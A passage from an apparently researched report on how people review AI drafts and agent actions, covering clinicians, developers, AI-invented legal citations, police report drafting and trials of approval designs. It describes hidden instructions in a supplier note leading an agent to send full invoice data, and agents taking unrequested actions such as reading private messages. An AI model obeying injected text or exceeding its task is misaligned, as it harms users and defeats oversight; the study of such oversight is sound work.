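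A third of the developers surveyed said they had become less careful over time, and the real share may be higher, since people don't always notice when this happens. One interviewee said that checking defeats the purpose of a faster tool if "every 10 seconds I have to click something". The developers' claim that they check dangerous requests closely also fits badly with Anthropic's test, in which most people approved a clearly dangerous command. But the two groups were different, and the survey's volunteers may care more than most about permissions. Developers may also examine a deletion closely when they notice it, but miss one among fifty harmless requests.

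Of those surveyed, 74% said they review the agent's changes by hand afterwards. This can catch bad code before anyone uses it, but it can't restore a deleted file that has no backup or recall a password the agent has already sent elsewhere.

### What logs cannot show

A log can show that a clinician opened a message and sent the draft unchanged 21 seconds later. She may have read the draft and agreed with it, or she may have been distracted by a phone call. The Dutch researchers excluded messages where the clinician took more than ten minutes to start a reply, because long gaps probably meant interruptions, but such a cut-off cannot identify someone who looked away for 20 seconds.

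A discarded draft may also have influenced the reply. Suppose the lamp-shop manager reads the agent's refusal, finds it too stiff, and types her own two-line refusal instead of editing it. The log would count the draft as unused, and her reply would share few words with it, even though she would have offered $60 if she hadn't read it. In the experiments with opinionated writing assistants, some people rejected the suggestions but still wrote in response to them. So the roughly 80% of drafts that clinicians left unused may still have had an effect.

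A hospital could test whether drafts influence what clinicians advise by hiding them for a random half of its messages. It would then compare the advice in all the replies, such as how often clinicians told patients to come in, including replies that clinicians started from a blank page. Tai-Seale's study had a suitable comparison group but measured time and length. Its finding that replies became longer doesn't answer the question, because the average would rise even if only the replies based on drafts were longer.

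Refusals are ambiguous too. Salerno and colleagues point out that a developer who rejects a request may object to that one action or to the agent's whole approach, and they recommend that tools let users say which.

### Why portals and coding tools differ

The gap between 20% for clinicians and 97% for developers understates the difference, because the two figures count different things. A clinician "uses" a draft when she chooses it as a starting point, while a developer approves an action exactly as it stands. The closest equivalent in a portal is sending a draft with little or no editing, and the rate was 2.6% in the one system that reported it.

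Refusing takes more work for a developer than for a clinician. A clinician who ignores a draft only has to type about 34 words, while a developer who refuses a command holds up work she asked for and then has to explain what the agent should do instead. Developers may also see dozens of approval prompts in one task, whereas clinicians in the Stanford pilot answered fewer than two messages with drafts per day on average. Most of those prompts are for harmless commands, but many portal drafts needed work, so clinicians were reminded more often that checking was worthwhile.

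Perhaps the most important difference is whether people already know what they want to say. A doctor who reads that a patient feels sick usually has a reply in mind, or at least a question. A developer who asked for a working login page has no opinion about an individual command used to build it. The 39% rejection rate for plans supports this explanation, because the same kind of user, in the same product, disagrees far more often when asked about the goal than when asked about a step.

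The lamp-shop manager resembles both groups. Like the doctor, she can decide how to answer a late refund request before she reads the draft. But she can send the refusal with one click, she has a long queue, and most of the agent's drafts are good enough that she rarely has a reason to stop.

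## Signed documents that carried AI errors: courts and police

Lawyers, judges and police officers vouch for documents by signing them. A lawyer's signature on a brief should mean that the cases it cites exist, and an officer's signature on a report should mean that the events happened as described. Courts have documented many signed filings with AI errors. There is much less evidence about police reports, partly because the company behind the most popular drafting product chose not to keep the first drafts the product generates.

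### What a lawyer's signature certifies

In US federal courts, Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure requires at least one lawyer, or the party if they have no lawyer, to sign every written motion. According to Florida Justice's summary, *Fed. R. Civ. P. 11*, the signer certifies that, to the best of their knowledge "after a reasonable inquiry", the filing has no improper purpose and the law supports its arguments. A lawyer who sincerely trusts a fake case therefore still breaks the rule if a reasonable inquiry would have exposed it.

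The U.S. District Court for the District of Wyoming's *Order on Sanctions and Other Disciplinary Action* (2025) dealt with a motion in a family's lawsuit against Walmart and an electric bike company. Eight of the nine cases cited in the motion did not exist. One lawyer had drafted it with an AI tool. It also carried the electronic signatures of his supervisor and a local lawyer, but according to Wyoming's Office of Bar Counsel, neither had helped draft or review it.

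Those two lawyers were among the three who signed the motion, but they had not read it. They argued that they should not be responsible for a motion they had not written. Judge Kelly Rankin disagreed, writing in the order that a signature ensures that the lawyer "read the document and conducted a reasonable inquiry into the existing law", and that nobody can delegate this duty (quoted in LawNext, 2025).

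When several people sign a document, each can assume that another has checked it, so more signatures do not necessarily mean more checks. The U.S. District Court for the District of Kansas ordered all five lawyers named in the signature blocks of two filings to explain AI-generated citations that none of them had confirmed.

A further promise about AI use may not help either. In *Mattox v. Product Innovations Research* (2025), a case in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Oklahoma, the judge already had guidelines on disclosing and certifying the use of AI. The lawyers broke both those guidelines and Rule 11 in a series of filings that the judge said "were trusted, but never verified". We can't tell from one case how many other lawyers the guidelines made more careful. But lawyers signed carelessly before AI, too. In *The Deceptively Simple Rule 11 Signature Requirement*,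 Richmond (2025) writes that lawyers often sign court papers without considering what signing means.

### Two rulings that judges withdrew

Judges' offices have made similar mistakes. On 30 June 2025, Judge Julien Neals of New Jersey issued an opinion in a securities case that misstated the outcomes of earlier cases and quoted words that did not appear in them, according to MeriTalk. In a letter that October, Neals (2025) said that a law school intern had used ChatGPT for the research without permission or telling anyone.

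On 20 July 2025, Judge Henry Wingate of Mississippi temporarily blocked a state law against diversity programmes in public schools. Senator Grassley (2025) listed the order's errors in a letter to him: it named parties who were not in the case, misquoted the law and referred to declarations by four people who appear nowhere in the record. Wingate (2025) replied that a law clerk had used the AI tool Perplexity to help draft the order, and blamed "a lapse in human oversight".

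Both judges wrote that their staff normally put every draft through several levels of review, including software that checks citations, and that these early drafts had gone onto the public record without that review. If so, the cases show that staff could skip the review, not that reviewers did it badly. Neither judge said whether he had read the ruling before it went out, and both had a reason to prefer the explanation that someone had released the wrong file.

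The defendants' lawyers pointed out the errors in both rulings. In the New Jersey case, they wrote to the court 22 days after the opinion appeared. Opposing lawyers know how to check a citation and have a strong reason to do so, while a patient who receives a mistaken reply from a clinic usually lacks both the skill and a strong reason to check it.

Neals has since put his ban on generative AI in writing. Wingate now has a second clerk review every draft before it reaches him, and his staff attach a printed copy of every case it cites. Staff can't print a case that doesn't exist, so this should expose invented ones. Someone still has to read the copies to find real cases that don't support the argument.

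### Counting the errors that courts noticed

Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, keeps a public database of court decisions about AI-invented material. He had identified 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026, according to Robert (2026) in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*. Most involve people who represented themselves, but more than 800 involve licensed lawyers, as Hicks (2026) notes in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*.

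Charlotin's database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, is mostly limited to decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on invented material. It leaves out fake citations that lawyers delete before filing and those that nobody looks up. Nobody knows how many filings began as AI drafts, so the database can't show how often such drafts lead to these errors. Charlotin thinks there are not "that many cases, all things considered", which may be true of the errors that courts notice.

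The count has fallen this year, from 462 cases in the first quarter to 435 in the second and 376 in the third. Charlotin attributes this mostly to better AI, which would reduce the number of bad drafts without making anyone check them more carefully. Suppose AI drafts contained 1,000 fake citations in one quarter and lawyers removed 600, so 400 reached the courts. If better tools then produced only 500 and lawyers removed 150, the number reaching the courts would fall to 350, even though the share that lawyers caught had dropped from 60% to 30%.

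Comparisons between lawyers have the same weakness. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society examined 114 of the database's cases involving lawyers. Of the 129 firms and government offices in those cases, about half were solo practices and another 39.5% were firms with 2 to 25 lawyers. Lawyers who work alone have no colleague to check their drafts, but they may also use different AI tools or use AI more often. The sample doesn't show how many careful filings each kind of firm made.

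Fake citations are also the easiest AI errors to prove. Hicks describes tests by the legal AI company Harvey in which even the strongest models sometimes conceded points that a client did not need to give up, or dropped strong arguments from earlier filings. A brief with these faults can look normal and cite only real cases, so a lawyer might check every citation and still give up a point she would have fought for if she had written the brief herself. A judge would be unlikely to sanction her, and her case would not appear in the database.

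### From a body camera to a signed report

Police officers can now approve AI accounts of events they witnessed. Axon's *Draft One User Guide* (2026) describes how the company's software produces them. When an officer stops recording, the system uploads the body camera's audio and transcribes it. Five minutes later the officer can request a draft by selecting the recording, entering the type of incident, the seriousness of any charge and whether there was an arrest, and choosing a length of about 200 to 800 words. The software then suggests details that may be missing, and the officer can type or dictate them. Draft One combines the transcript and the officer's entries into a narrative, by default in the first person, as if the officer had written it. The officer can insert it into the report or discard it.

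The product uses what people said and does not process the video. When a suspect silently drops a bag, the draft mentions it only if someone described it aloud or the officer adds it. Axon therefore advises officers to narrate what they see while at the scene.

An officer who was there is better placed to notice such an omission than a manager who knows a case only from an email. Axon also displays the footage beside the draft, which can help. But when a department creates a new user role, permission to view footage is off by default, though people in that role can still generate drafts from the transcripts.

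Axon's guide describes several safeguards:

| Safeguard | What it requires of the officer | Setting |
|---|---|---|
| Placeholders | Fill in or delete bracketed notes where the audio lacked information | Standard |
| Planted errors | Remove absurd sentences, such as one about a spy network of squirrels | Optional |
| Minimum change | Change 10%, 20%, 30% or 40% of the words | Optional, and may be only a recommendation |
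| Blocked incidents | Write reports on felonies and arrests without Draft One | On by default, but departments can turn it off |
| Signed statement | Type their name to confirm that they reviewed the report and that it matches their recollection | Standard, with adjustable wording |

The planted errors make it harder to submit a report without looking at it. But an officer can find a planted squirrel by skimming, while catching a plausible mistake about who spoke first means checking the draft against the recording or memory. If Axon recorded how often officers tried to submit reports with the squirrels still in them, departments would at least learn how often officers had not read the draft.

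Requiring a minimum amount of change is a poor test of whether an officer read the draft, because deleting or moving words counts. With a 10% threshold, an officer could meet the requirement on a 400-word draft by moving 40 words to another paragraph. If the draft was already accurate, a forced change might make it worse. The rule would also make the edit rate useless as evidence of careful review, because every officer would have to edit every draft.

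In one version of the product, officers can copy up to half of a draft, 250 characters at a time, before the software asks them to sign the statement. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, also found that Axon had told police in Frederick, Colorado, that a bug let officers get around the reading safeguards at least three times.

### Why the first draft matters

When EFF investigated Axon's Draft One in 2025, the product did not save the AI's draft after an officer copied the text and closed the window. Nobody could later establish which words in a report came from the officer and which from the software. An Axon product manager said in a public discussion that not saving the drafts was "by design", because the company did not want to create "disclosure headaches" for its customers.

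The police in Lafayette, Indiana, told EFF they had no way to list which reports began in Draft One. The sheriff's office in Palm Beach County, Florida, found more than 3,000 such reports from about four months, but only because it required a disclosure in each one and could search for the product's name.

California's governor signed *SB 524* on 10 October 2025, according to Police1's *Calif. passes transparency requirements for police use of generative AI report writing*. The law requires a police report written with AI to name every AI program used and state that AI wrote all or part of it. The officer must sign to verify that they reviewed the contents and that the facts are true. The department must keep the first draft for as long as it keeps the final report, according to the California State Senate. It must also record who used the AI and which footage they relied on, and the law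 does not treat the AI's draft as an officer's statement, according to AGORA's summary, *California SB 524*. Utah's earlier law requires a disclaimer and makes officers certify that they checked the report for accuracy.

Axon announced a setting that keeps the original draft, planned for December 2025. It is off by default, so a department that needs the drafts has to turn it on.

If a police department keeps the AI's first drafts, it can measure how many of the AI's errors its officers correct. Suppose reviewers compare the first drafts of 200 finished reports with the footage and find a significant error in 20 of the drafts. If officers corrected eight of those errors in the final reports, their catch rate is 40%. Without the drafts, the reviewers could find only the 12 remaining errors and could not tell whether the AI or the officers had introduced them.

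EFF is too optimistic in arguing that first drafts would let judges readily see which parts an officer wrote and which the computer wrote. The officer may have typed or dictated details before Draft One produced anything, and the software works these details into its narrative, so a sentence in the first draft may have come from the officer. Axon does not store the officer's original words for comparison. The draft also can't show what the officer would have written without it.

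According to Axon's *Detailed Description of Use Case*, the company is developing a system that compares drafts with finished reports to learn each department's preferred style, so that officers have less to edit. The system keeps only the patterns that appear in more than 60% of a department's reports, so it would discard a correction to what one suspect said, which is the kind of edit that shows an officer was checking. If the system works, edit rates will fall even if officers read as carefully as before.

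### Signing unread and signing under the draft's influence

EFF asks what Draft One does when a suspect says "yeah" just to show that he is listening. Suppose a draft reports such a "yeah" as an admission that the suspect owned a bag. An officer might sign the draft without reading it, in which case anchoring plays no part. Or an officer might read it, be unsure what the suspect meant, and come to remember an admission because the draft describes one, which would be anchoring. Both cases produce the same draft and the same final report, so comparing the two documents would not show which had happened.

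The court cases mostly involve people who did not read or did not check what they signed. Two of the Wyoming lawyers signed a motion they had never reviewed. The lawyer who drafted it presumably read it but did not look up the cases it cited, and he admitted that his reliance on the AI was misplaced. His mistake fits automation bias better than anchoring, because a case either exists or doesn't, and a search would have shown which.

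Placeholders and planted errors can push people to read, but they don't help when an officer reads the draft and finds it convincing. She signs Axon's statement confirming that the report matches her recollection only after she has read the draft. If the draft has changed what she remembers, she can sign in good faith even if the report is wrong. Draft One already lets officers dictate their own account before it writes anything. Comparing that dictation with the signed report would show whether their story changed, but Axon does not keep the dictation.

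## Trials of ways to make approval more independent

The remedy researchers have studied most is to make people think about a case before they see the AI's answer. An officer who dictates her own account before Draft One writes anything is using a version of this. Other trials have changed what the approval screen displays, who writes the text, or what people gain by checking it. Most of them measured whether people caught errors, and few looked at whether a sound draft replaced the decision someone would have made alone.

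### Making people think first

A cognitive forcing function is a step, such as a checklist or a pause before a diagnosis, that interrupts a quick judgement and makes a person reason about the case. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three of them with 199 people in the United States. Participants looked at photos of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate, and chose a lower-carbohydrate replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient for 75% of the meals.

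Some participants saw the AI's suggestion and its explanation immediately. Others had to wait 30 seconds for the suggestion, click a button to see it, or answer first, with the chance to revise afterward.

| Share who picked the right ingredient | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| All meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Meals where the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |

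Wrong suggestions lowered people's accuracy by 41 points when they appeared immediately. Forcing recovered 19 of those points but made almost no difference to accuracy over all the meals. Since the AI was wrong about a quarter of the meals, the averages imply that people were right on roughly 72% of the others when the suggestion appeared immediately, and on 67% with forcing. So forcing probably made people reject some good advice too, as seemed to happen with the radiologists who answered first.

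The AI's mistakes in this experiment were all omissions. It failed to recognise the starchiest food on the plate and suggested replacing something else, so people had to look at the photo themselves to catch the mistake. That is encouraging for cases like the bare wire in the lamp, which a manager would find in the customer's message but not in the draft.

The experiment found no measurable difference between the three forcing designs. It therefore provides no evidence that committing to an answer works better than a 30-second wait, although most theories of anchoring suggest it would.

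People found the forcing designs more complex. They also tended to do worse when the AI was wrong if they liked and trusted the system more, so a company that chose its approval screen by user satisfaction might choose a less safe one. Buçinca and colleagues report that forcing helped people who enjoy demanding thought the most, but this depends on the measure. When the AI was wrong, those people gained more on the complete answer, which included the replacement. In finding the right ingredient to replace, they improved from 8% to 29% and everyone else improved from 9% to 26%.

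Cognitive forcing has had less success with long texts. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026), 214 people reviewed an AI's plans and drafts for five writing tasks, such as reorganising the minutes of a council meeting. Three of the plans contained a planted error that carried over into the draft. One group answered questions about the assumptions behind the plan, another considered what would happen if an important step changed, a third did both and a fourth did neither.

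People who examined assumptions accepted fewer faulty drafts than those who considered changes. But after correction for multiple comparisons, none of the three groups given questions differed reliably from the group without them. In another of the paper's analyses, which adjusts for differences between people and tasks, the assumption questions instead roughly halved the odds of accurate feedback. The paper's conclusion that these questions reduce overreliance is therefore uncertain. In separate interviews with 12 people, the questions often led participants to return to source documents they had barely looked at, which may be the most useful effect of such questions.

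### Highlighting what to check

Highlighting takes less effort from people because it points them to particular passages. *Nudge Users to Catch Generative AI Errors*, in MIT Sloan Management Review, describes a field experiment by MIT researchers and the consulting firm Accenture. The participants were 140 Accenture research professionals, according to *Enhancing AI accuracy by nudging users to catch generative AI errors* by Chakraborty (2024), the firm's chief responsible AI officer. They had 70 hours to write two executive summaries of company profiles, and could use as much or as little of a text from ChatGPT as they liked.

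Orange highlights marked statements that might be untrue. Blue text below the draft listed points from the prompt that the draft omitted. Purple marked statements that matched the prompt and known sources. One group saw all three colours, another saw only orange and blue, and a third saw none.

| | No highlights | Orange and blue | All three colours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omissions detected | 17% | 54% | 48% |
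| Extra time, first task | – | No significant increase | 43% |
| Extra time, second task | – | No significant increase | 61% |

People without highlights also missed more errors than the others, by 31% in the first task and 10% in the second. Marking suspected problems helped a good deal without clearly taking more time, while also marking correct passages slowed people down and brought no visible benefit.

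The result for omissions matters most because omissions are among the hardest errors to notice in a finished draft. People with highlights still dealt with only about half of the missing points, even though these were listed directly below the text. Some may have judged a point too minor to include.

A working product would also have to find the problems itself, whereas the highlights in this experiment came partly from people. If software can detect that a refusal doesn't address a bare wire, the shop could have the agent rewrite the refusal before the manager sees it. Highlights are more useful when the software detects a possible problem but can't confirm it.

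Highlights could also make unmarked text look safe. Radiologists missed far more cancers when an AI marked nothing on the image, and approvers might likewise skim a paragraph with no orange highlights. The researchers left some planted errors unhighlighted, which could have tested this, but the article doesn't report results for those errors separately.

The final summaries were still 60% to 80% identical to ChatGPT's text, so people corrected the drafts more than they replaced them. People who saw highlights did not report being more aware of what errors to look for. Stackpole reports in *To help improve the accuracy of generative AI, add speed bumps* that Gosline, the MIT researcher who worked with Accenture on the experiment, sees this as a sign of overconfidence. People may also have relied on the highlights to find errors, in which case they would be no better at finding them without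 the highlights.

### Screens that describe the consequences

An approver can't judge a request if the screen leaves out the facts that make it harmful. Suppose a user tells an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the full invoice data into a file. The agent then asks permission to send that file to the auditor, and both the recipient and the file name look right.

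*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tested four approval screens with 80 volunteers, 20 per screen. Each volunteer made 12 decisions, for a total of 960. Half of the requests broke the user's instructions.

| Screen | Harmful requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
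| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Details, user's instructions and a log of every step | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| Same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

The last screen shows the user's original restriction verbatim, followed by a statement that the file was built from raw invoice rows and that approval would send it to the auditor. It highlights the earlier steps that support this statement, but the reviewer decides whether sending the file would break the restriction.

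The catch rate rose from 45% on the first screen to 76% on the last, and the false-alarm rate rose from 8% to 14%. Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. The last two screens contain the same facts, but the last had an adjusted rate of harmful approvals 7.9 points lower, with a plausible range from 19.7 points lower to 3.8 points higher. Organising the facts around the consequence may help, but the study is too small to establish this. Both screens took at least twice as long as the short description and were more tiring.

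Whether the extra caution is worthwhile depends on how common harmful requests are. If 10 requests in 1,000 were harmful and these rates held, the consequence screen would stop about three more harmful requests than the short description, but also about 58 more legitimate ones. That could be worthwhile for bank transfers but not for calendar invitations.

The screen did not help with requests whose harm depended on a chain of steps. People approved 7 of 30 such requests whether they saw the log or the consequence statement. The screen also relies on software to work out the consequence. The volunteers saw only correct statements, but in a separate test the software missed or could not classify 13 of 120 violations. Hossain and colleagues acknowledge that a confident but wrong statement could cause automation bias, and recommend testing whether reviewers would notice one.

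When the same software blocked suspicious actions without a reviewer, one agent carried out harmful actions in 6 of 120 runs instead of 52, and another in 7 instead of 58. Each agent completed four fewer of its 120 legitimate tasks. It may make more sense for software to block clear violations and refer the cases it can't classify to people.

### Rules that users write in advance

A person could also decide in advance what an agent may do. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested this in August 2026 with 113 people who did not work in software. They supervised an agent through a simulated day of emails, travel and purchases. Eleven of the agent's 18 actions were necessary for the assigned tasks, and the other seven, such as reading private messages, went beyond them.

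One group approved or refused every action. In the second group, an AI model allowed some actions and referred the rest to the user. The third group wrote four rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data.

The rule writers stopped the smallest share of actions that went beyond the task, about 40%, compared with 60% in the group that decided on everything and 54% in the group with the AI reviewer. The difference between the rule writers and the AI reviewer group is less certain, because it was not statistically significant after a strict correction for multiple comparisons. Yan recruited some of the rule writers later, without random assignment, but excluding them did not change the pattern.

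The rules did little because 114 of the 140 were set to "ask", which only postponed the decision. When the agent then asked about an action outside the task, the rule writers approved it 67% of the time, compared with 40% in the group that saw every request. Part of this gap is a selection effect, since people who had chosen "never" did not see those requests. But the rule writers let more through even counting everything their "never" rules blocked. They may have felt already protected by their rules, though the study did not test this.

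An action beyond the task can be welcome. All 31 rule writers who were asked about phoning the airport to confirm a flight agreed to it, and many travellers would too. But 17 of 23 let the agent read private messages, which is harder to explain. A "never" rule for private data would have blocked every such action without interfering with the assigned tasks, but only 10 of the 35 rule writers chose one.

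Rules reduced the average number of requests from 18 to 10.9. People spent 129 seconds on permissions, including the time to write the rules, compared with 142 seconds when they approved everything. This difference could be due to chance. All three groups felt about equally in control.

For the lamp shop, a rule to offer a half refund when a late complaint includes a photo of shipping damage would put the manager's own decision into the draft, while a rule such as "ask me about late refunds" would change nothing for her.

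### Replacing the finished draft

In some designs, the person decides what to say before the AI helps with the wording. Miura, Matsumoto and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Supporting Formal Email Exchange by Answering AI-Generated Questions*, built an email assistant of this kind called ResQ. It reads an incoming message and turns each point that needs a reply into a multiple-choice question. The user picks answers or adds her own, and the assistant then writes a draft for her to edit.

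The lamp-shop manager would have to choose between paying the refund in full, in part or not at all before the AI wrote a reply, so she would not see a polite refusal first. But the AI would write the questions and the options, so it could still influence her. If it offered only a full refund or a refusal, she might not think of paying $60, even though she could type it in. She would still have to check the finished draft for mistakes such as a false 14-day limit.

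Miura and colleagues tested ResQ in a controlled experiment with 12 people and a field study with eight. People replied faster and with less effort when they answered ResQ's questions than when they wrote instructions for an AI, and the emails were of similar quality. But people felt less agency and less control over the text. Neither study compared ResQ with ready-made drafts or measured whether people caught errors.

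In the other design, the person writes the whole text and the AI only comments on it. *AnchoredAI* (Lou, Crowley and colleagues, 2025) compared AI comments attached to specific passages of a writer's document with AI feedback in a chat window. With attached comments, writers made more targeted revisions and felt a stronger sense of control and ownership, but had to put in more mental effort.

A manager using such a tool might type a two-line offer of $60, and the tool could then comment that the customer had also mentioned a bare wire. The AI could catch her omissions this way without giving her a decision to approve. But she would lose most of the time that drafts save, and comments can steer a writer too. Lou and colleagues compared two ways of giving feedback, so their study doesn't show whether people who get comments decide more independently than people who get drafts.

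### Testing attention with known bad drafts

In seeded testing, an organisation mixes drafts it knows to be wrong into the ordinary queue and counts how many the approver catches. Airports use a similar method, called threat image projection. Software inserts a picture of a weapon or explosive into the X-ray image of a real bag, records whether the screener reports it, and then reveals that the threat was artificial.

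Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026) suggest the same for banks in *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*. Their draft framework classifies agents by how independently they act. If an agent's approval records show that people accept its actions by reflex, the framework puts the agent in a more autonomous class, even if the software is set to require approval for every action. Seeded errors would help to show whether people are approving by reflex, along with approval times, edit rates and rejection rates.

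This is a proposal, and Hsu and colleagues report no trial of it. Anthropic's experiment, in which 13.6% of testers refused a dangerous command, shows that one planted item can reveal a lot about a group. Assessing one person takes many more items. If the lamp-shop manager catches 12 of 20 seeded drafts, her catch rate appears to be 60%, but her true rate could plausibly be about 40% to 80%. With 100 seeded drafts, the range narrows to roughly 50% to 70%. If 2% of the queue were seeded, she would have to review 5,000 drafts to encounter 100 seeded ones.

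Seeding drafts with deliberate errors might improve a reviewer's attention as well as measure it. People miss more targets when targets are rare, and seeding makes errors more common. The reviewer would probably catch more of the AI agent's real mistakes, but also doubt more good drafts. The seeded errors would have to resemble the agent's real ones, since someone who catches every misspelling may still miss that a draft fails to answer a safety complaint. The software must also stop a seeded draft from going out if the reviewer approves it. Catching every seeded error would not show whether sound drafts influence the reviewer's decisions.

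### Paying people to work it out themselves

Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, argue that people may rely on an AI too much because checking is not worth their while. In their model, a rational person accepts the AI's answer when:

AI's chance of being right ≥ own chance of being right − effort ÷ (reward for a right answer + penalty for a wrong one)

Suppose a right answer pays 6 pence, a wrong one costs nothing, and working it out feels like a penny's worth of effort. Someone who would be right 80% of the time should accept the answer of any AI that is right at least 63% of the time, because 0.80 − 1/6 is about 0.63. Even if she knows she is more accurate than the AI, the extra accuracy isn't worth the effort.

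A bonus for solving the problem alone can close this gap. The researchers tested two versions of the bonus with 180 people who identified objects in distorted photos with an AI's help. One group earned 6 pence per right answer and no bonus. A second group earned 3 pence per right answer, plus another 3 if they had chosen to solve the photo themselves. A third group also earned 3 pence per right answer, but their bonus was 6 pence and applied only to photos where the AI had low confidence. The maximum earnings were £1.80 in every group.

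The targeted bonus reduced overreliance and improved results. The flat bonus encouraged people to chase the extra money at the expense of accuracy.

Rewards for accuracy alone have a mixed record. Beck and colleagues found that a bonus for the most accurate 10% made no meaningful difference. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) also found no benefit from an accuracy bonus. Raters working without AI were right 67.3% of the time without the bonus and 68.9% with it. Those who had an AI's search results and evidence were right 73.3% of the time without the bonus and 72.4% with it. The paper notes that an earlier study, *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022), found less overreliance with larger payments. That study gave the same people a high bonus for half of the questions and a low one for the rest.

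Holstein and colleagues may have succeeded because they paid for effort on the photos where it was most likely to help, whereas Beck's bonus rewarded overall accuracy.

The lamp shop would struggle to copy the targeted bonus, because it can't tell whether the manager worked out a reply herself and has no list of correct answers for cases like a late refund. If it paid her for each edit, she could earn the money by changing only the greetings. It would be easier to stop rewarding her for emptying the queue quickly, and to allow extra time for the cases where the agent's confidence is lowest.

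### What each remedy offers and costs

Warnings are the easiest remedy to add and have the worst record. They did not make writers edit more in Röttger's study or reduce the attitude shift in Williams-Ceci's. Atlassian's "Early Draft" label did better, but it came with a direct request for criticism.

| Remedy | Evidence | Cost or limit |
|---|---|---|
| Answering first, waiting, or asking to see the AI's answer | Right choices when the AI was wrong rose from 8% to 27% (Buçinca and colleagues) | More complex to use, with no gain in overall accuracy |
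| Questions about the AI's plan | No reliable gain over having no questions (Ghosh and colleagues) | An extra step before every review |
| Highlighting suspected problems | Omissions detected rose from 17% to 54% (MIT Sloan Management Review) | Something must find the problems first |
| Screens organised around consequences | Harmful approvals fell from 55% to 24%, mostly because of added facts (Hossain and colleagues) | Twice the time, and more legitimate requests refused |
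| Rules written in advance | Stopped fewer unrequested actions than case-by-case approval, 40% against 60% (Yan) | Fewer requests, but no clear saving in time |
| Questions before the draft | Faster and less work than writing instructions, with no test of errors (Miura and colleagues) | Weaker sense of control |
| Comments on the person's own text | More targeted revisions than with a chat window (Lou and colleagues) | More effort, and the person writes the text |
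| Seeded bad drafts | Proposed for banks, without a trial (Hsu and colleagues) | Many seeded drafts needed to assess one person |
| Bonus for solving cases alone | Less overreliance when aimed at cases where the AI was unsure (Holstein and colleagues) | Needs known right answers, and a flat bonus backfired |
| General warnings | No measurable benefit in two sets of writing experiments | Almost free, but may give false reassurance |

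## How much safety an approval step adds

How many bad drafts an approver stops depends on how many reach her as well as on how many she notices. The number that still goes out is:

bad drafts sent = drafts × error rate × (1 − catch rate)

Suppose an agent writes 1,000 drafts, 5% of them are bad, and the approver catches 30% of the bad ones. She stops 15 of the 50 bad drafts and sends 35. These figures are invented, but 30% is close to what Biro's physicians managed. She would send 43 bad drafts at the 13.6% catch rate in Anthropic's test of dangerous commands, and only five or six at the 89% that senior radiologists reached when searching for errors.

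This formula compares approval with sending every draft unread. A shop that used to write its own replies needs to compare approval with writing them. If the manager made mistakes in 3% of the replies she wrote herself, she would have sent 30 bad replies in 1,000, compared with 35 when she approves drafts. Switching to approval would then have made the shop slightly less safe, even though she catches errors in the drafts.

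The formula also treats all errors as equally harmful. Suppose 45 of the 50 bad drafts would each cost the shop $10 and the other five would each cost $1,000, for a total of $5,450. Two approvers who each stop 15 bad drafts have the same catch rate, 30%. If the first stops only $10 errors, she prevents $150 of harm, or 3% of the total. If the second stops 13 of the $10 errors and two of the $1,000 errors, he prevents $2,130, or 39%.

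### Adding a second approver

A second person who also catches 30% of bad drafts would let through an average of 24.5 of the 35 that got past the first, if the two people miss errors independently. If they miss exactly the same drafts, all 35 still go out.

The truth is usually somewhere in between, because some errors are harder for everyone. Suppose half of the 50 bad drafts contain visible errors, such as a wrong digit, which each approver catches 55% of the time. The other half contain hidden errors, such as an unanswered safety complaint, which each catches 5% of the time. Each approver still catches 30% overall, but the number that gets past both is:

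(25 × 0.45²) + (25 × 0.95²) ≈ 28

About 23 of these 28 drafts contain hidden errors. The second approver mostly catches more of the kinds of errors that the first was already good at catching.

People may also check less carefully when they know someone else is checking, as the five lawyers in the Kansas case may have done. If sharing the job reduced each approver's catch rate from 30% to 16%, two approvers would stop no more bad drafts than one working alone.

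A second approver helps most if she works separately and has different information. Under *Article 14* of the EU's AI Act, an organisation that uses AI to identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data may not act on an identification until at least two competent people have "separately verified and confirmed" it. The rule has not yet taken effect, and it allows exceptions for policing, migration, border control and asylum.

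### When the agent improves

Suppose a better model reduces the error rate from 5% to 1%. Errors are now rare and the manager has come to trust the drafts, so the share of errors she catches falls from 30% to 15%.

| Illustrative case, per 1,000 drafts | Bad drafts | Stopped | Sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% errors, no approver | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| 5% errors, one approver who catches 30% | 50 | 15 | 35 |
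| 5% errors, two approvers who miss independently | 50 | 25.5 | 24.5 |
| 5% errors, two approvers who miss the same drafts | 50 | 15 | 35 |
| 1% errors, no approver | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 1% errors, one approver who catches 15% | 10 | 1.5 | 8.5 |

Customers are much safer with the better agent, but the approver now adds little to their safety. The better agent writes 40 fewer bad drafts, and she stops an average of 1.5 of the remaining ten. With the old agent, she would have had to catch 80% of the bad drafts to match the better agent with no approver.

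Spending money on better drafts may therefore add more safety than spending it on more approvers. Hsu and colleagues think a bank's agent may be safer if it acts without approval, within software-enforced limits and with a tested way of stopping safely, than if it relies on a person who no longer pays attention.

### The cost of false alarms

An approver also stops or spoils some good drafts, and reading takes time. A fuller estimate is:

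net benefit = (bad drafts stopped × cost of each) − (good drafts spoiled × cost of each) − cost of the approver's time

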